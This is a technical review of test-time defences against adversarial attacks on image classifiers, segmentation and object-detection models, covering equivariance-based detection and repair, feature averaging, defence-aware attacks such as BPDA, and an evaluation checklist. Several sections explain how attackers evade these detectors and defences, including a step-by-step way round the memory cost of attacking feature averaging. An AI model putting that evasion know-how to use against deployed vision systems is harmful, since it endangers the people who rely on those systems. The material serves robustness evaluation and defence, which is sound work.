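|---|---|---|---|
| Horizontal flip | 0.936 | 0.976 | 0.966 |
| Zoom by 5% | 0.932 | 0.974 | 0.964 |
| Gamma change | 0.906 | 0.954 | 0.941 |

A gamma change brightens or darkens some tones in an image more than others. It did only slightly worse than the flip, so a colour change can expose an attack, even though Gurbaxani and Mishra's false tennis ball persisted after a 50% increase in brightness. Combining several transformations worked about as well as using one. Training a CIFAR-10 classifier on flipped images also made no meaningful difference to the detector, perhaps because such training requires the right label on each copy but not identical probabilities.

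An attacker who knew about the detector could usually evade it. Bahat and colleagues set the threshold to flag 1% of clean images. With the flip, 2% of attacked images escaped detection when the attacker ignored the detector, and 100% did when the attacker took it into account. Taking it into account raised the largest change to a pixel value only from about 12 to 18 colour levels on average.

The attack became harder when the classifier's raw scores were divided by a small number, called the temperature, before being converted to probabilities. At a temperature of 0.12, 53% of attacked images still escaped detection, but the largest pixel change in each image averaged 51 levels, which is easy to see. The researchers attribute this to the low temperature concentrating the comparison on the few most likely classes. But a low temperature also pushes probabilities towards 0 and 1, where gradients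 can become tiny, so the attacker's search may simply have stalled.

### Variance across aligned outputs

Mao and colleagues extend detection to dense outputs by adding up the squared differences between the original output and each aligned output:

V(x) = Σᵢ ‖ gᵢ⁻¹(F(gᵢ(x))) − F(x) ‖².

Here F is the whole model, so the detector compares predictions instead of internal features. A larger V means less equivariance.

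They support this measure with the estimate of average pixel error introduced earlier, √(2/π) × the average of √(σ² + B²). For one pixel, let Z₀ be the original prediction, Y the true value, and μ and σ the mean and spread of the aligned predictions. The derivation makes two assumptions:

- Z₀ behaves like a random draw from a normal distribution with mean μ and spread σ.
- Y − μ behaves like normal noise with mean zero and spread B.

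The error is |Z₀ − Y|. If the two sources of noise are also independent, Z₀ − Y is normal with mean zero and variance σ² + B². The average absolute value of such a variable is √(2/π) times its standard deviation, which gives the formula.

An attack can easily violate the assumption about Z₀. An attacker usually computes the perturbation for the original view, so the prediction for that view may lie far outside the range of the others. Suppose a pixel shows a car, and the model assigns "car" an average probability of 0.8 across eight transformed copies, with a spread of 0.1, but a probability of 0.1 in the original. With B = 0.2, the estimated error is 0.18, but the actual error is 0.9.

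The detector handles this case better than its theory does. For one pixel and one class, the sum over k copies splits into two parts:

V = k [ σ² + (μ − Z₀)² ].

In the example, the spread contributes only 0.08, but the gap between the original and the average raises V to 4.0. An attack that mainly affects the original view therefore produces a strong signal.

#### The stated guarantee

Mao and colleagues also bound how far an image's average error ē can be from the estimate. If each pixel's error lies between a and b, and the image has n pixels, they state that

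|ē − estimate| < (b − a) · √( ln(1/δ) / n )

with probability at least δ. This should read 1 − δ. In the proof, δ is the bound on the probability that the estimate misses by more than this margin. Taken as printed, the statement would promise more certainty with a smaller margin, since raising δ shrinks the right-hand side.

The proof uses Hoeffding's inequality, which assumes independent errors, but a model that mislabels one pixel of a car often mislabels those around it. A Cityscapes image shrunk to 680 by 340 has 231,200 pixels, so with δ = 0.05 the formula gives a margin of 0.4% of the error range. If errors came in independent blocks of 1,000 pixels, there would be about 231 independent errors and the margin would be 11%. The variance may still rank images usefully, but the bound gives little reason to trust it as a precise estimate of error.

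### Tests on corrupted images

Mao and colleagues tested this detector on 15 common corruptions, such as noise, blur, fog and heavy compression. None of them is an adversarial attack. The averages over the 15 published AUROC scores are as follows:

| Dataset | Rotation prediction | Contrastive loss | Invariance | Equivariance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cityscapes | 48.9 | 59.8 | 91.1 | 97.6 |
| PASCAL VOC | 49.1 | 55.6 | 60.6 | 86.9 |
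| COCO | 93.4 | 70.2 | 97.3 | 98.0 |

Equivariance does much better than invariance on PASCAL VOC, where invariance often does worse than chance. For an effect like frosted glass, invariance scores 21 and equivariance 95. The low invariance score means that corrupted images usually look more consistent than clean ones. Blurring may remove the detail that makes pooled features differ between views.

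For the three kinds of random noise on PASCAL VOC, however, invariance scores 99 and equivariance 98. An adversarial perturbation also consists of small changes all over the image, so it may resemble noise more than fog or blur. The large average lead on corruptions may therefore not carry over to attacks.

The results also show that an alarm doesn't always mean an attack. Equivariance separates foggy Cityscapes images from clear ones with an AUROC of 98, so a car with this detector might keep raising alarms in fog. The detector also reacts to unfamiliar scenes, though when a PASCAL VOC model was shown Cityscapes images, equivariance scored 71 and invariance 95. Similarly, Bahat and colleagues found that their measure separated a classifier's ordinary mistakes from its correct answers with an AUROC of 0.852 on ImageNet.

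### Repairing only the flagged images

A false alarm does less harm if the defence repairs the flagged image instead of rejecting it. When Mao and colleagues repair only the images that look attacked, they identify them by the equivariance score of the internal features, not the output variance. An image that scores above the threshold keeps its ordinary prediction.

Repairing every clean Cityscapes image lowers mIoU by 20.34 points, to 37.95. Repairing only the images that this check flags lowers it by 7.16 points, to 51.13, which suggests that false alarms are common. If flagged images lose about as much as the others would, the check flags roughly 35% of clean images. The same calculation gives 50% for PASCAL VOC and 24% for COCO. These figures are rough because mIoU is not a simple average over images and the flagged images may be unusually difficult.

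Mask R-CNN returns to its full clean score of 34.5, so false alarms did no measurable harm there. A very lenient threshold would produce the same result but miss many attacks. Mao and colleagues write that checking first doesn't significantly weaken the defence, but they publish no scores for attacked images and don't give the thresholds. On Cityscapes under PGD, attacked images score 30.76 with repair and 1.31 without it, so missing a tenth of them would lower the score to about 27.8.

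### Average time and peak memory

For COCO segmentation on one A6000 graphics card, an ordinary prediction takes 0.016 seconds, the check takes 0.169 and the repair adds 1.637. If f is the share of images that the detector flags, the average time per image in seconds is

0.016 + 0.169 + 1.637f.

The flag rate depends on false alarms as well as attacks. Suppose 1% of images contain an attack, and the detector catches 95% of them but also flags 5% of clean images. Then

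f = 0.01 × 0.95 + 0.99 × 0.05 = 0.059,

and the average time is 0.28 seconds. About 84% of the flagged images are clean, even though the detector is right 95% of the time on both kinds of image. Other flag rates give these averages:

| Share of images flagged | Average time (s) | Compared with no defence |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 0.20 | 13 times |
| 5.9% | 0.28 | 18 times |
| 35% | 0.76 | 47 times |
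| 100% | 1.82 | 114 times |

Repairing an image without checking it first takes 1.65 seconds, so checking first saves time unless the detector flags more than about 90% of images. But an image that passes the check still takes 0.185 seconds, which limits the system to about five images a second. Keeping up with a camera that records 30 frames a second would require a faster graphics card, smaller images or fewer transformations.

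Checking first doesn't reduce peak memory, because the system must still keep 10.4 GB available to repair any image that fails the check. The longest delay also stays at about 1.8 seconds. An attacker who couldn't change the output might still slow the system down by sending images that trigger repairs.

### Detectors for object boxes

There appears to be no published detector that aligns an object detector's boxes across flips or resizes to find small pixel perturbations. The closest recent work compares two models on the same image. Chen, Monteuuis and Petit (2026), in *Multi-Task Consistency-based Detection of Adversarial Attacks*, match the boxes from an object detector with the objects found by an instance segmentation model. A pair matches if the class is the same and the IoU exceeds a threshold such as 0.5. Their consistency score simplifies to

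C = 2M / (N₁ + N₂),

where M is the number of matches and N₁ and N₂ are the numbers of objects that each model reports. If one model reports ten objects, the other reports eight and six match, C is 12/18, or 0.67.

All 30 pairs of models tested on BDD100K detected attacks with an AUC above 85%, and the best reached 99.9%. The attack was 40-step PGD at ε = 16/255, four times the bound in most of the segmentation experiments. Surprisingly, the best pairs had similar architectures. A perturbation made for one model also harmed the other, but it produced different false objects in each, so few of them matched. Attacks were harder to detect at smaller bounds.

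Chen and colleagues also designed an attack that fools both models while rewarding agreement between them. C was 0.52 under this attack, compared with 0.34 under an attack on both models without the reward and 0.91 on clean images. The detection AUC was still 0.95 when the reward was weighted heavily. The system processed 20 images a second.

The same score could compare a single detector's outputs on two views of an image. The defender would run the detector on the image and its mirror image, flip the second set of boxes back and count the matches. Flips and resizes would suit this better than rotations, which change the size of upright boxes even when the detector is right.

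Such a test would have to tolerate the disagreement that occurs without an attack. Tung, Goel and colleagues (2022), in *Why Accuracy Is Not Enough*, measured how often detectors find the same objects in consecutive frames of unattacked video. Consistency ranged from 83.2% to 97.1%, depending on the detector and the video. In one example, Mask R-CNN missed a woman in one frame, then found her but missed a man 0.03 seconds later. If flipped copies disagree as often as consecutive frames do, a test that treated every missing box as a sign of attack would raise many false alarms.

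Video also allows a comparison without a transformation. *A Real-Time Defense Against Object Vanishing Adversarial Patch Attacks for Object Detection* (2024) compares a detector's outputs for frames half a second apart. The mean squared difference averaged 25.5 between clean frames and 46.9 when a patch that hides objects had appeared in one of them. Only a large difference triggers the slower search for the patch, much as a low equivariance score triggers a repair. *Connecting the Dots* (2020) instead looks for objects that don't fit their surroundings.

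For backdoors, the warning sign can be too little variation between views. *Test-Time Backdoor Detection for Object Detection Models* describes blending other backgrounds faintly into the image and measuring how much the confidence of each box varies. Confidence in real objects varies because detectors rely partly on context, whereas a trigger that creates a false object keeps almost the same confidence against every background. The method therefore flags boxes whose confidence is too stable. A test that flagged only unstable boxes would catch many pixel perturbations but miss this kind of trigger.

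## Tests in which the attacker knows the defence

Most of the gains described so far come from tests in which the attacker computed the perturbation for the undefended model. An attacker who knows about the defence can instead compute a perturbation for the model and defence together. Only tests with this kind of attacker show whether the defence makes the system harder to attack or just disrupts perturbations computed without it.

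The true robust score of a defended model D is its score under the worst perturbation that the bound allows:

robust score = the minimum over |δ| ≤ ε of score( D(x + δ), y ).

Nobody can try every perturbation, so an attack only gives an upper limit on the defended model's score under the worst perturbation, and a stronger attack lowers this limit. If the attacker looks for the worst perturbation for the undefended model, the limit can be far too high, because the worst perturbation for the defended model is usually different.

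Suppose a classifier is right on 40 of 100 attacked images, and a repair corrects 20 of the other 60. The defended accuracy appears to be 60%. An attacker who targets the repaired output might find new perturbations for all 20. Because the repair changes pixel values, the attacker might also succeed on five of the 40 images that the classifier got right without it. Accuracy would then be 35%, lower than the 40% without the defence.

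### Nine defences tested again

Croce and colleagues attacked nine test-time defences for classifiers, using full knowledge of how each one worked. The table gives accuracy under attack on CIFAR-10, with ε = 8/255 except where stated. The base model is the same classifier without the test-time defence.

| What the defence does | Reported (%) | Re-tested (%) | Base model (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adds a layer that solves a differential equation | 57.76 | 52.2 | 53.9 |
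| Corrects internal activations (ε = 2/255) | 34.5 | 5.6 | 0.0 |
| Changes the image to raise the loss for all classes | 65.70 | 61.0 | 63.0 |
| Raises confidence in the class already predicted | 79.2 | 66.6 | 66.6 |
| Makes outputs for two views agree | 51.02 | 3.7 | 0.0 |
| Makes the image look clean to a second network trained with the classifier | 65.07 | 12.6 | 7.7 |
| Makes the image look clean to a separate attack detector | 52.65 | 43.8 | 49.3 |
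| Lowers the contrastive loss | 63.83 | 58.4 | 59.4 |
| Removes noise with a generative model | 69.71 | 33.7 | 0.0 |

The original claim for the defence that corrects activations was about 50%, but Croce and colleagues measured 34.5% when they repeated the original attack.

Five of the defences used a base model that already resisted attacks. Four of these did worse than their base model, and the fifth did no better. The four defences without such a base model kept gains of 3.7 to 33.7 points, but even the best of them scored far below an ordinary adversarially trained classifier.

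The defence that fell from 51.02% to 3.7% is a different version of the rotation-prediction defence, from the same 2020 paper by Shi, Holtz and Mishne. This form of invariance repair changes the image until the classifier gives similar outputs for two altered copies. In the original tests, a one-step attack often did more damage than PGD, which is a warning sign because an attack with more steps should do at least as well. Croce and colleagues ran their attack for 1,000 iterations and averaged the gradients over all the intermediate images that the repair produced, which pushed each of them towards a wrong label.

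One defence makes a classifier more confident in the class it already predicts. This doesn't change the prediction, but it flattens the loss, so an attacker who follows gradients or confidence scores makes little progress. This effect, called gradient obfuscation, can raise measured robustness without making the classifier more robust. When Croce and colleagues ran an attack that uses only the predicted label, accuracy was 66.6% both with and without the defence.

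Croce and colleagues also found a mistake in several evaluations. AutoAttack, a standard collection of attacks on classifiers, returns the original image by default when it fails to fool the model. An evaluator who runs it on a robust base model and passes the results to the defended model is therefore testing mostly clean images. This procedure gave an accuracy of 60.9% for the defence based on a differential equation. When they instead passed on the images with the highest loss, including those that hadn't fooled the base model, accuracy was 52.2%.

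### The dispute over batch size

The contrastive defence compares each image with others in the same batch. The original experiments used batches of 512 images, but Croce and colleagues used batches of 50 so that the attack would fit on one graphics card. They acknowledged that the smaller batches might weaken the defence.

Mao and colleagues, some of whom developed the contrastive defence, replied that the smaller batch did weaken it. In their ImageNet test with a batch of 400, the defended classifier had 28.8% accuracy under BPDA, compared with 26.5% for the undefended classifier.

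The objection is reasonable, since a larger batch gives the contrastive loss more images to compare. But Croce and colleagues had checked their smaller version against the original type of attack, and it scored 63.9%, close to the reported 63.83%. The smaller batch therefore made little difference when the attacker ignored the defence, although it could matter more when the attacker takes the defence into account. The reply also uses a different dataset and classifier and half the perturbation bound, so it doesn't settle what happened on CIFAR-10, but repeating the re-test with 512 images would.

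The released code takes its comparison images from the batch under attack. Croce and colleagues also tested the repair with separate comparison images hidden from the attacker, and found no improvement over the base model, even against perturbations made for the base model alone. Some of the original gain may therefore have come from comparing attacked images with one another.

### A penalty for breaking equivariance

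Mao and colleagues tested their own repair against two attacks that take it into account. The first adds the equivariance score S to the attacker's objective:

maximise L(f(x + δ), y) + λ · S(x + δ) subject to |δ| ≤ ε.

The first term makes the output wrong. The second keeps the features consistent across the transformed copies, so the repair has less to correct. A larger λ gives more weight to consistency.

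Mao and colleagues argue that this puts the attacker in a "lose-lose" situation, because the repair can undo a perturbation that ignores equivariance, and respecting equivariance leaves less of the perturbation bound for making the output wrong. They searched for the most damaging λ on the ordinary Cityscapes model and chose 1,000, which gave a repaired mIoU of 30.28, compared with 30.76 under plain PGD. The penalty lowered the score by 0.02 points on the adversarially trained Cityscapes model and made no difference on ImageNet.

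The perturbation budget isn't scarce on an ordinary model, contrary to this argument's assumption that fooling the model and defeating the defence compete for it. *On Evaluating the Adversarial Robustness of Semantic Segmentation Models* (Halmosi and Jelasity, 2023) shows a randomly chosen street scene in which changes of at most 0.28 colour levels made an ordinary network mislabel 99.18% of the pixels. The repair experiments allow changes of up to 4 levels, about 14 times as large, so an attacker could use most of the budget to defeat the defence.

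The penalty also targets the wrong quantity, because it makes the attacked image look consistent before the repair, while the attacker needs the output to be wrong afterwards. The repair still runs when the score is high. With the large step size used for the ordinary models, it moves nearly every pixel value by the full repair bound whatever the starting score, which may disrupt a perturbation that had looked consistent. The attack's failure is therefore weak evidence that the defence works.

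Croce and colleagues say that a defence-aware attack should be stronger than an ordinary one. They criticise the 2021 evaluation of the contrastive defence because its penalty attack was no stronger than an ordinary attack.

### Attacking the repaired output with BPDA

The second attack, BPDA, targets the output after repair. At each step, the attacker runs the whole repair, computes the gradient of the loss at the repaired image, and uses that gradient to update the attacked image as if the repair had changed nothing.

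These are the scores that Mao and colleagues report for the ordinary models. The last row is mask AP and the others are mIoU.

| Dataset or model | No defence | Rotation | Contrastive | Invariance | Equivariance |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cityscapes | 1.31 | 6.20 | 4.78 | 6.82 | 11.64 |
| PASCAL VOC | 6.46 | 8.23 | 5.45 | 15.15 | 25.68 |
| COCO | 2.62 | 1.15 | 2.35 | 17.13 | 18.69 |
| Mask R-CNN | 0.0 | 0.3 | 1.7 | 8.7 | 9.9 |

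Equivariance still ranks first in every case, but BPDA removes much of its gain under plain PGD. It retains 35% of that gain on Cityscapes, 52% on PASCAL VOC, 73% on COCO and 46% for Mask R-CNN. Invariance retains 42%, 27%, 68% and 67% of its gain, respectively.

When the attacker knows the defence, the lead of equivariance over invariance shrinks from 16.3 points to 4.8 on Cityscapes and from 8.4 to 1.2 for Mask R-CNN, but grows from 4.4 to 10.5 on PASCAL VOC. Equivariance stays ahead in all three comparisons, but most of its large advantage on Cityscapes, which seemed the clearest case for dense constraints, depends on the attacker not knowing about the defence.

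These results also contradict the lose-lose argument for ordinary models. An attacker who took the repair into account reduced the Cityscapes score from 30.76 to 11.64. Adversarial training without repair gave better results on that dataset, both under PGD (26.61) and on clean images.

In the targeted attack on Cityscapes, BPDA partly restored the attacker's false scene after equivariance repair. Compared with plain PGD, it raised the overlap with the target from 14.96 to 25.82 and lowered the overlap with the true labels from 30.01 to 20.14. When the defence used invariance instead, BPDA produced almost the same overlap with the target (25.64) but less overlap with the true labels (17.73).

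The adversarially trained models give a different picture:

| Model | No defence | Noise | Rotation | Contrastive | Invariance | Equivariance |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cityscapes (mIoU) | 26.61 | 27.00 | 26.37 | 28.50 | 23.31 | 29.83 |
| ImageNet (accuracy, %) | 26.5 | 28.0 | 27.9 | 28.8 | 28.9 | 30.4 |

On Cityscapes, the model now scores 3.3 points lower with invariance repair than with no repair. Mao and colleagues conclude that invariance relied mostly on gradient obfuscation and isn't an effective test-time constraint for segmentation. Equivariance still gives a gain of 3.2 points on Cityscapes and 3.9 on ImageNet, and they conclude that BPDA cannot undermine it on the trained Cityscapes model.

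### Was the BPDA attack strong enough?

On the trained Cityscapes model, equivariance repair scored 29.83 under BPDA, which takes the defence into account, and 29.65 under plain PGD, so the defence-aware attack was slightly less effective. An attacker who knows the defence can always reuse the PGD perturbation, so the true robust score can't be above 29.65. The contrastive defence shows the same pattern, with 28.50 under BPDA and 28.14 under PGD. The differences are small enough to be chance, but a strong defence-aware attack should have produced a clear drop. The lack of a clear drop could mean that the defences are sound or that the attack is weak.

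The attack may be weak. Mao and colleagues ran it for only 10 steps on the ordinary models, with 20 repair steps inside each. They describe this as 200 backward steps, but the attacker changes the perturbation only 10 times. They don't give a separate step count for the trained model. Segmentation attacks often need many more steps, even against undefended models.

The repair is also random, because the defender adds noise at every step, so a gradient computed from a single run may reflect that run's noise. Expectation over transformation would average the gradient over many runs, but Mao and colleagues don't describe using it. In their ImageNet test, adding plain random noise to the image still seemed to gain 1.5 points under BPDA, the same as under PGD. One would expect this if the attacker hadn't accounted for the randomness.

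The repair's large steps cause a further difficulty, because the sign of the noisy gradient alone determines which way each pixel value moves. If the attacker changes the image by a tiny amount and the noise stays the same, no sign flips and the repair vector r doesn't change. The derivative of x + r then equals the derivative of x, so BPDA's identity approximation is exact. But a real attack step is much larger and can flip many signs at once. Each flip moves a pixel value by twice the repair bound, or 12 levels on Cityscapes, and the gradient doesn't reflect these jumps. An attacker could replace the sign function with a smooth curve when computing gradients, or average gradients over the intermediate images as Croce and colleagues did.

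The choice of loss also matters. The BPDA experiments appear to use the ordinary training loss, since their undefended scores are identical to those under PGD. Mao and colleagues did not combine BPDA with Houdini, the strongest attack on the undefended trained model, so the repaired model's score under that combination is unknown.

A better attack would probably further reduce the gains that remain for the ordinary models, and the trained model has only about 3 points of gain to lose. Croce and colleagues' attack took more than 5 points from the contrastive defence, enough to erase its reported gain of about 4. The equivariance repair came after their study, and nobody appears to have tested it in the same way. The earlier comparison of repair bounds used the same BPDA attack, so a better attack could also change which bound is best.

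A longer attack is practical. At about 1.65 seconds per repair, 300 attack steps on a COCO image would take a little over eight minutes, so an evaluator could attack 500 such images in about three days on one graphics card.

### Feature averaging under attack

Feature averaging is easier to test properly than repair is, because it involves no random noise, search or sign function. An attacker can compute exact gradients through all the shifted copies without BPDA.

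Lao and colleagues did this for an adversarially trained ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10, with ε = 8/255. These are the accuracies under attack:

| Attack | No defence (%) | Averaging, attacker unaware (%) | Averaging, attacker aware (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| One-step | 56.21 | 61.02 | 58.81 |
| PGD, 20 steps | 48.22 | 56.08 | 53.58 |
| PGD, 100 steps | 46.37 | 55.17 | 52.39 |
| Carlini–Wagner | 47.38 | 55.53 | 52.73 |
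| Worst of these for each image | 45.90 | 53.68 | 50.95 |
| AutoAttack | 44.11 | 49.78 | not reported |

Under the 100-step attack, accuracy falls from 55.17% to 52.39% when the attacker accounts for the averaging. This is still 6 points above the undefended classifier, so about two thirds of the gain remains. As expected, every score is lower when the attacker knows the defence than when it does not, which was not true of the BPDA results on the trained Cityscapes model.

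Lao and colleagues report that AutoAttack reduced accuracy to 49.78% without taking the averaging into account. This is lower than the accuracy in their defence-aware test, which they call the worst case. An attacker who knows the defence could use the same AutoAttack images, so the true robust accuracy is at most 49.78%. That is 5.7 points above the undefended model under the same attack, and a defence-aware version of AutoAttack might reduce the difference further. Some gain may well remain, as it did when Pérez and colleagues attacked their whole output-averaging ensemble.

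The Cityscapes results for feature averaging don't appear to come from defence-aware tests. Lao and colleagues say they followed the published procedures for CosPGD and SegPGD and added averaging at test time. They describe an attacker with access to every shifted copy only for classification, so their stereo, optical flow and depth results don't appear to come from defence-aware tests either. The published Cityscapes scores are best read as upper limits on robustness, because an attacker who computed gradients through all the copies could do at least as much damage, given enough steps.

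### Does the attacker run out of memory?

Lao and colleagues also argue that the time and memory needed for a defence-aware attack protect the defender. On CIFAR-10, the 100-step attack took eight times as long when it included the averaging. For one 224 by 224 image on a ResNet-50, peak memory rose from 346 MB to 10.6 GB, which they say makes such attacks impractical on standard hardware.

The attack does take longer, but its memory requirement would do little to deter an attacker. A consumer graphics card with 11 GB, such as the 1080 Ti that Lao and colleagues used for their own timings, has enough memory. The equivariance repair needs almost as much, 10.4 GB, just to defend an image. Lao and colleagues also call the increase exponential, but 49 copies needed only 31 times as much memory, which is less than proportional.

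An attacker can also avoid most of the increase. The memory is needed because the software stores every layer's results for all 49 copies at once. But the gradient of an average is the average of the gradients, so the attacker can handle the copies separately:

1. Run each shifted copy through the early layers, add its aligned features to a running total, and discard everything else.
2. Divide the total by 49, run the rest of the network, and compute the gradient of the loss with respect to the averaged features.
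3. Run the first copy again, this time storing its intermediate results, and pass one forty-ninth of that gradient back through it to the image.
4. Discard those results and do the same for the other copies, adding up the gradients.

The sum equals the gradient that the 10.6 GB method produces. Peak memory is close to that of an ordinary attack, but each copy needs one extra forward pass. The attacker could also use a few randomly chosen shifts at each step, which would take less computation but give a less exact gradient.

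Croce and colleagues suggest that the extra computation in test-time defences could become a strength if it forced the attacker to compute even more. An attacker who had a fraction of a second to respond to live video might not manage 100 steps through 49 copies. But an attacker who prepares a perturbed image in advance does this computation only once for that image, whereas the defender has to run the defence on every image the system processes.

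### Segmentation attacks have become stronger

The strength of a defence-aware attack depends on how well it searches, and attacks on segmentation models have improved considerably since the first tests of equivariance repair. In 2023, Halmosi and Jelasity showed that some adversarially trained segmentation models, published as robust, only appeared so because their gradients were obfuscated. One of the attacks that revealed this targets the network's internal features instead of its labels. It changes the image until the features point in the same direction as a random vector. This is a natural attack to try against defences that compare internal features.

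In 2024, Halmosi, Mohos and Jelasity, in *Evaluating the Adversarial Robustness of Semantic Segmentation*, extended this work to 22 robust models. They ran ten different attacks on every image with ε = 8/255 and kept the most damaging result. These are the mIoU scores for one architecture, PSPNet, on Cityscapes:

| Training | Clean | Ten attacks combined |
|---|---|---|
| PGD, half of the images attacked | 61.85 | 0.04 |
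| Divide-and-conquer, half attacked | 63.90 | 0.01 |
| SegPGD, half attacked | 59.71 | 0.01 |
| PGD, all attacked | 32.74 | 16.37 |
| SegPGD, all attacked | 31.19 | 20.29 |

Divide-and-conquer training sorts pixels into groups during the attack and treats each group differently. It was one of the best-known methods for making segmentation models robust, but the combined attack reduced the accuracy of models trained this way to almost zero. Training only on attacked images kept some robustness but roughly halved the score on clean images.

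This also casts some doubt on the base model in the repair experiments. Mao and colleagues' trained Cityscapes model lost only 5 points on clean images and scored 26.61 under PGD. Halmosi and colleagues found that models with close to normal clean scores were not very robust, so stronger attacks might lower this model's score well below 26.61, with or without repair. The two sets of results aren't directly comparable, though, because Mao and colleagues used a bound half as large.

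Testing with a single attack can make a model look much more robust than it is. On a DeepLabV3 model with divide-and-conquer training, one version of Dense Adversary Generation reduced the average per-image mIoU only from 49.63 to 45.29, while the ten attacks together reduced it to 0.02. No attack was the strongest on every model, and the combination often did more damage than any single attack.

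Halmosi and colleagues also show that the usual way of computing mIoU can hide the loss of small objects. Evaluators normally pool the pixels from all images before computing the IoU for each class. Suppose one image contains a bird of 9,000 pixels, which the model labels perfectly, and another contains a bird of 100 pixels, which it misses completely. The pooled IoU for birds is 9,000/9,100, or 99%, while the average of the two images' IoUs is 50%. For one of the most robust models on PASCAL VOC, mIoU under attack was 32.79 with pooling and 13.20 when averaged over images, because the attacks tended to erase small objects and leave large ones. Pooling could also make a repair look good when it restored roads and buildings but not pedestrians.

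The improvement continued in May 2026 with TsallisPGD, from Matyasko and colleagues. It replaces the usual per-pixel loss, −log p, with

L_q(p) = (1 − p^(1−q)) / (1 − q),

where p is the probability the model gives to the correct class. The effect is to multiply each pixel's usual gradient by p^(1−q). With q = −2, a pixel where p is 0.9 gets a weight of 0.73, while one where p is 0.01, which is already wrong, gets a weight of 0.000001. The attack therefore begins with the pixels that the model labels correctly and confidently. It then raises q steadily to 1, where the loss becomes the ordinary one.

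They gave every attack 300 steps and the same rule for choosing step sizes, so the differences come from the loss. These are some of the mIoU scores:

| Model | ε | Plain PGD loss | SegPGD | CosPGD | TsallisPGD |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PASCAL VOC, ordinary | 1/255 | 7.3 | 0.9 | 0.3 | 0.1 |
| Cityscapes, divide-and-conquer | 0.5/255 | 20.0 | 18.3 | 14.0 | 14.1 |
| PASCAL VOC, robust | 4/255 | 65.5 | 64.7 | 65.0 | 64.7 |
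| PASCAL VOC, robust | 8/255 | 45.8 | 39.1 | 40.1 | 39.0 |
| PASCAL VOC, robust | 12/255 | 23.2 | 11.6 | 12.6 | 9.7 |

At a bound of 12/255, the robust model's score under the plain loss is more than twice its score under TsallisPGD. At 4/255, the two scores differ by less than a point. The plain loss seems most misleading when a model is close to failing, because many pixels are then already wrong and dominate the search. The repaired models were in this range, with mIoU scores between about 12 and 30 under BPDA. TsallisPGD gave the lowest mIoU, or tied for it, in only 13 of 21 settings, so other attacks are still needed.

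Nobody appears to have used these newer losses in a defence-aware attack on equivariance repair or feature averaging. This would be straightforward, because the attacker would only need to change the loss computed from the defended output.

### What a sound test would include

Croce and colleagues give a checklist for evaluating test-time defences on classifiers, and most of it applies to dense prediction. The evaluator first finds the strongest attack on the undefended model and tests the resulting images on the defended one, including images that nearly fooled the undefended model. The evaluator then runs attacks that use only the system's outputs. If these attacks do more damage than gradient-based ones, the gradients are probably misleading.

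In the main test, the evaluator attacks the complete defence, using exact gradients where possible and several approximations where not. If the defence is randomised, the evaluator should average each gradient over many runs. The attack should start from several random points, use different losses, and continue until more steps no longer lower the model's score. For segmentation, at least one loss should concentrate on pixels the model still classifies correctly. For object detection, the attacks should try both to hide real objects and to create false ones.

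The evaluator then keeps the most damaging perturbation for each image. If the defence is random, the evaluator needs to score that perturbation again on fresh runs, because the worst of many results may only reflect an unlucky draw. The evaluator can also check the attack by raising the perturbation bound. The score should fall towards zero as the bound becomes very large, and if it levels off well above zero, the attack is failing.

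The defended and undefended models each need to be tested against the strongest attack found for that model, with the same bound on the perturbation. A useful report would give both scores, accuracy on clean images, per-image results that show whether small objects were missed, and the computing time for the defence and the attack. Small gains also need repeated runs to show how much the scores vary by chance.
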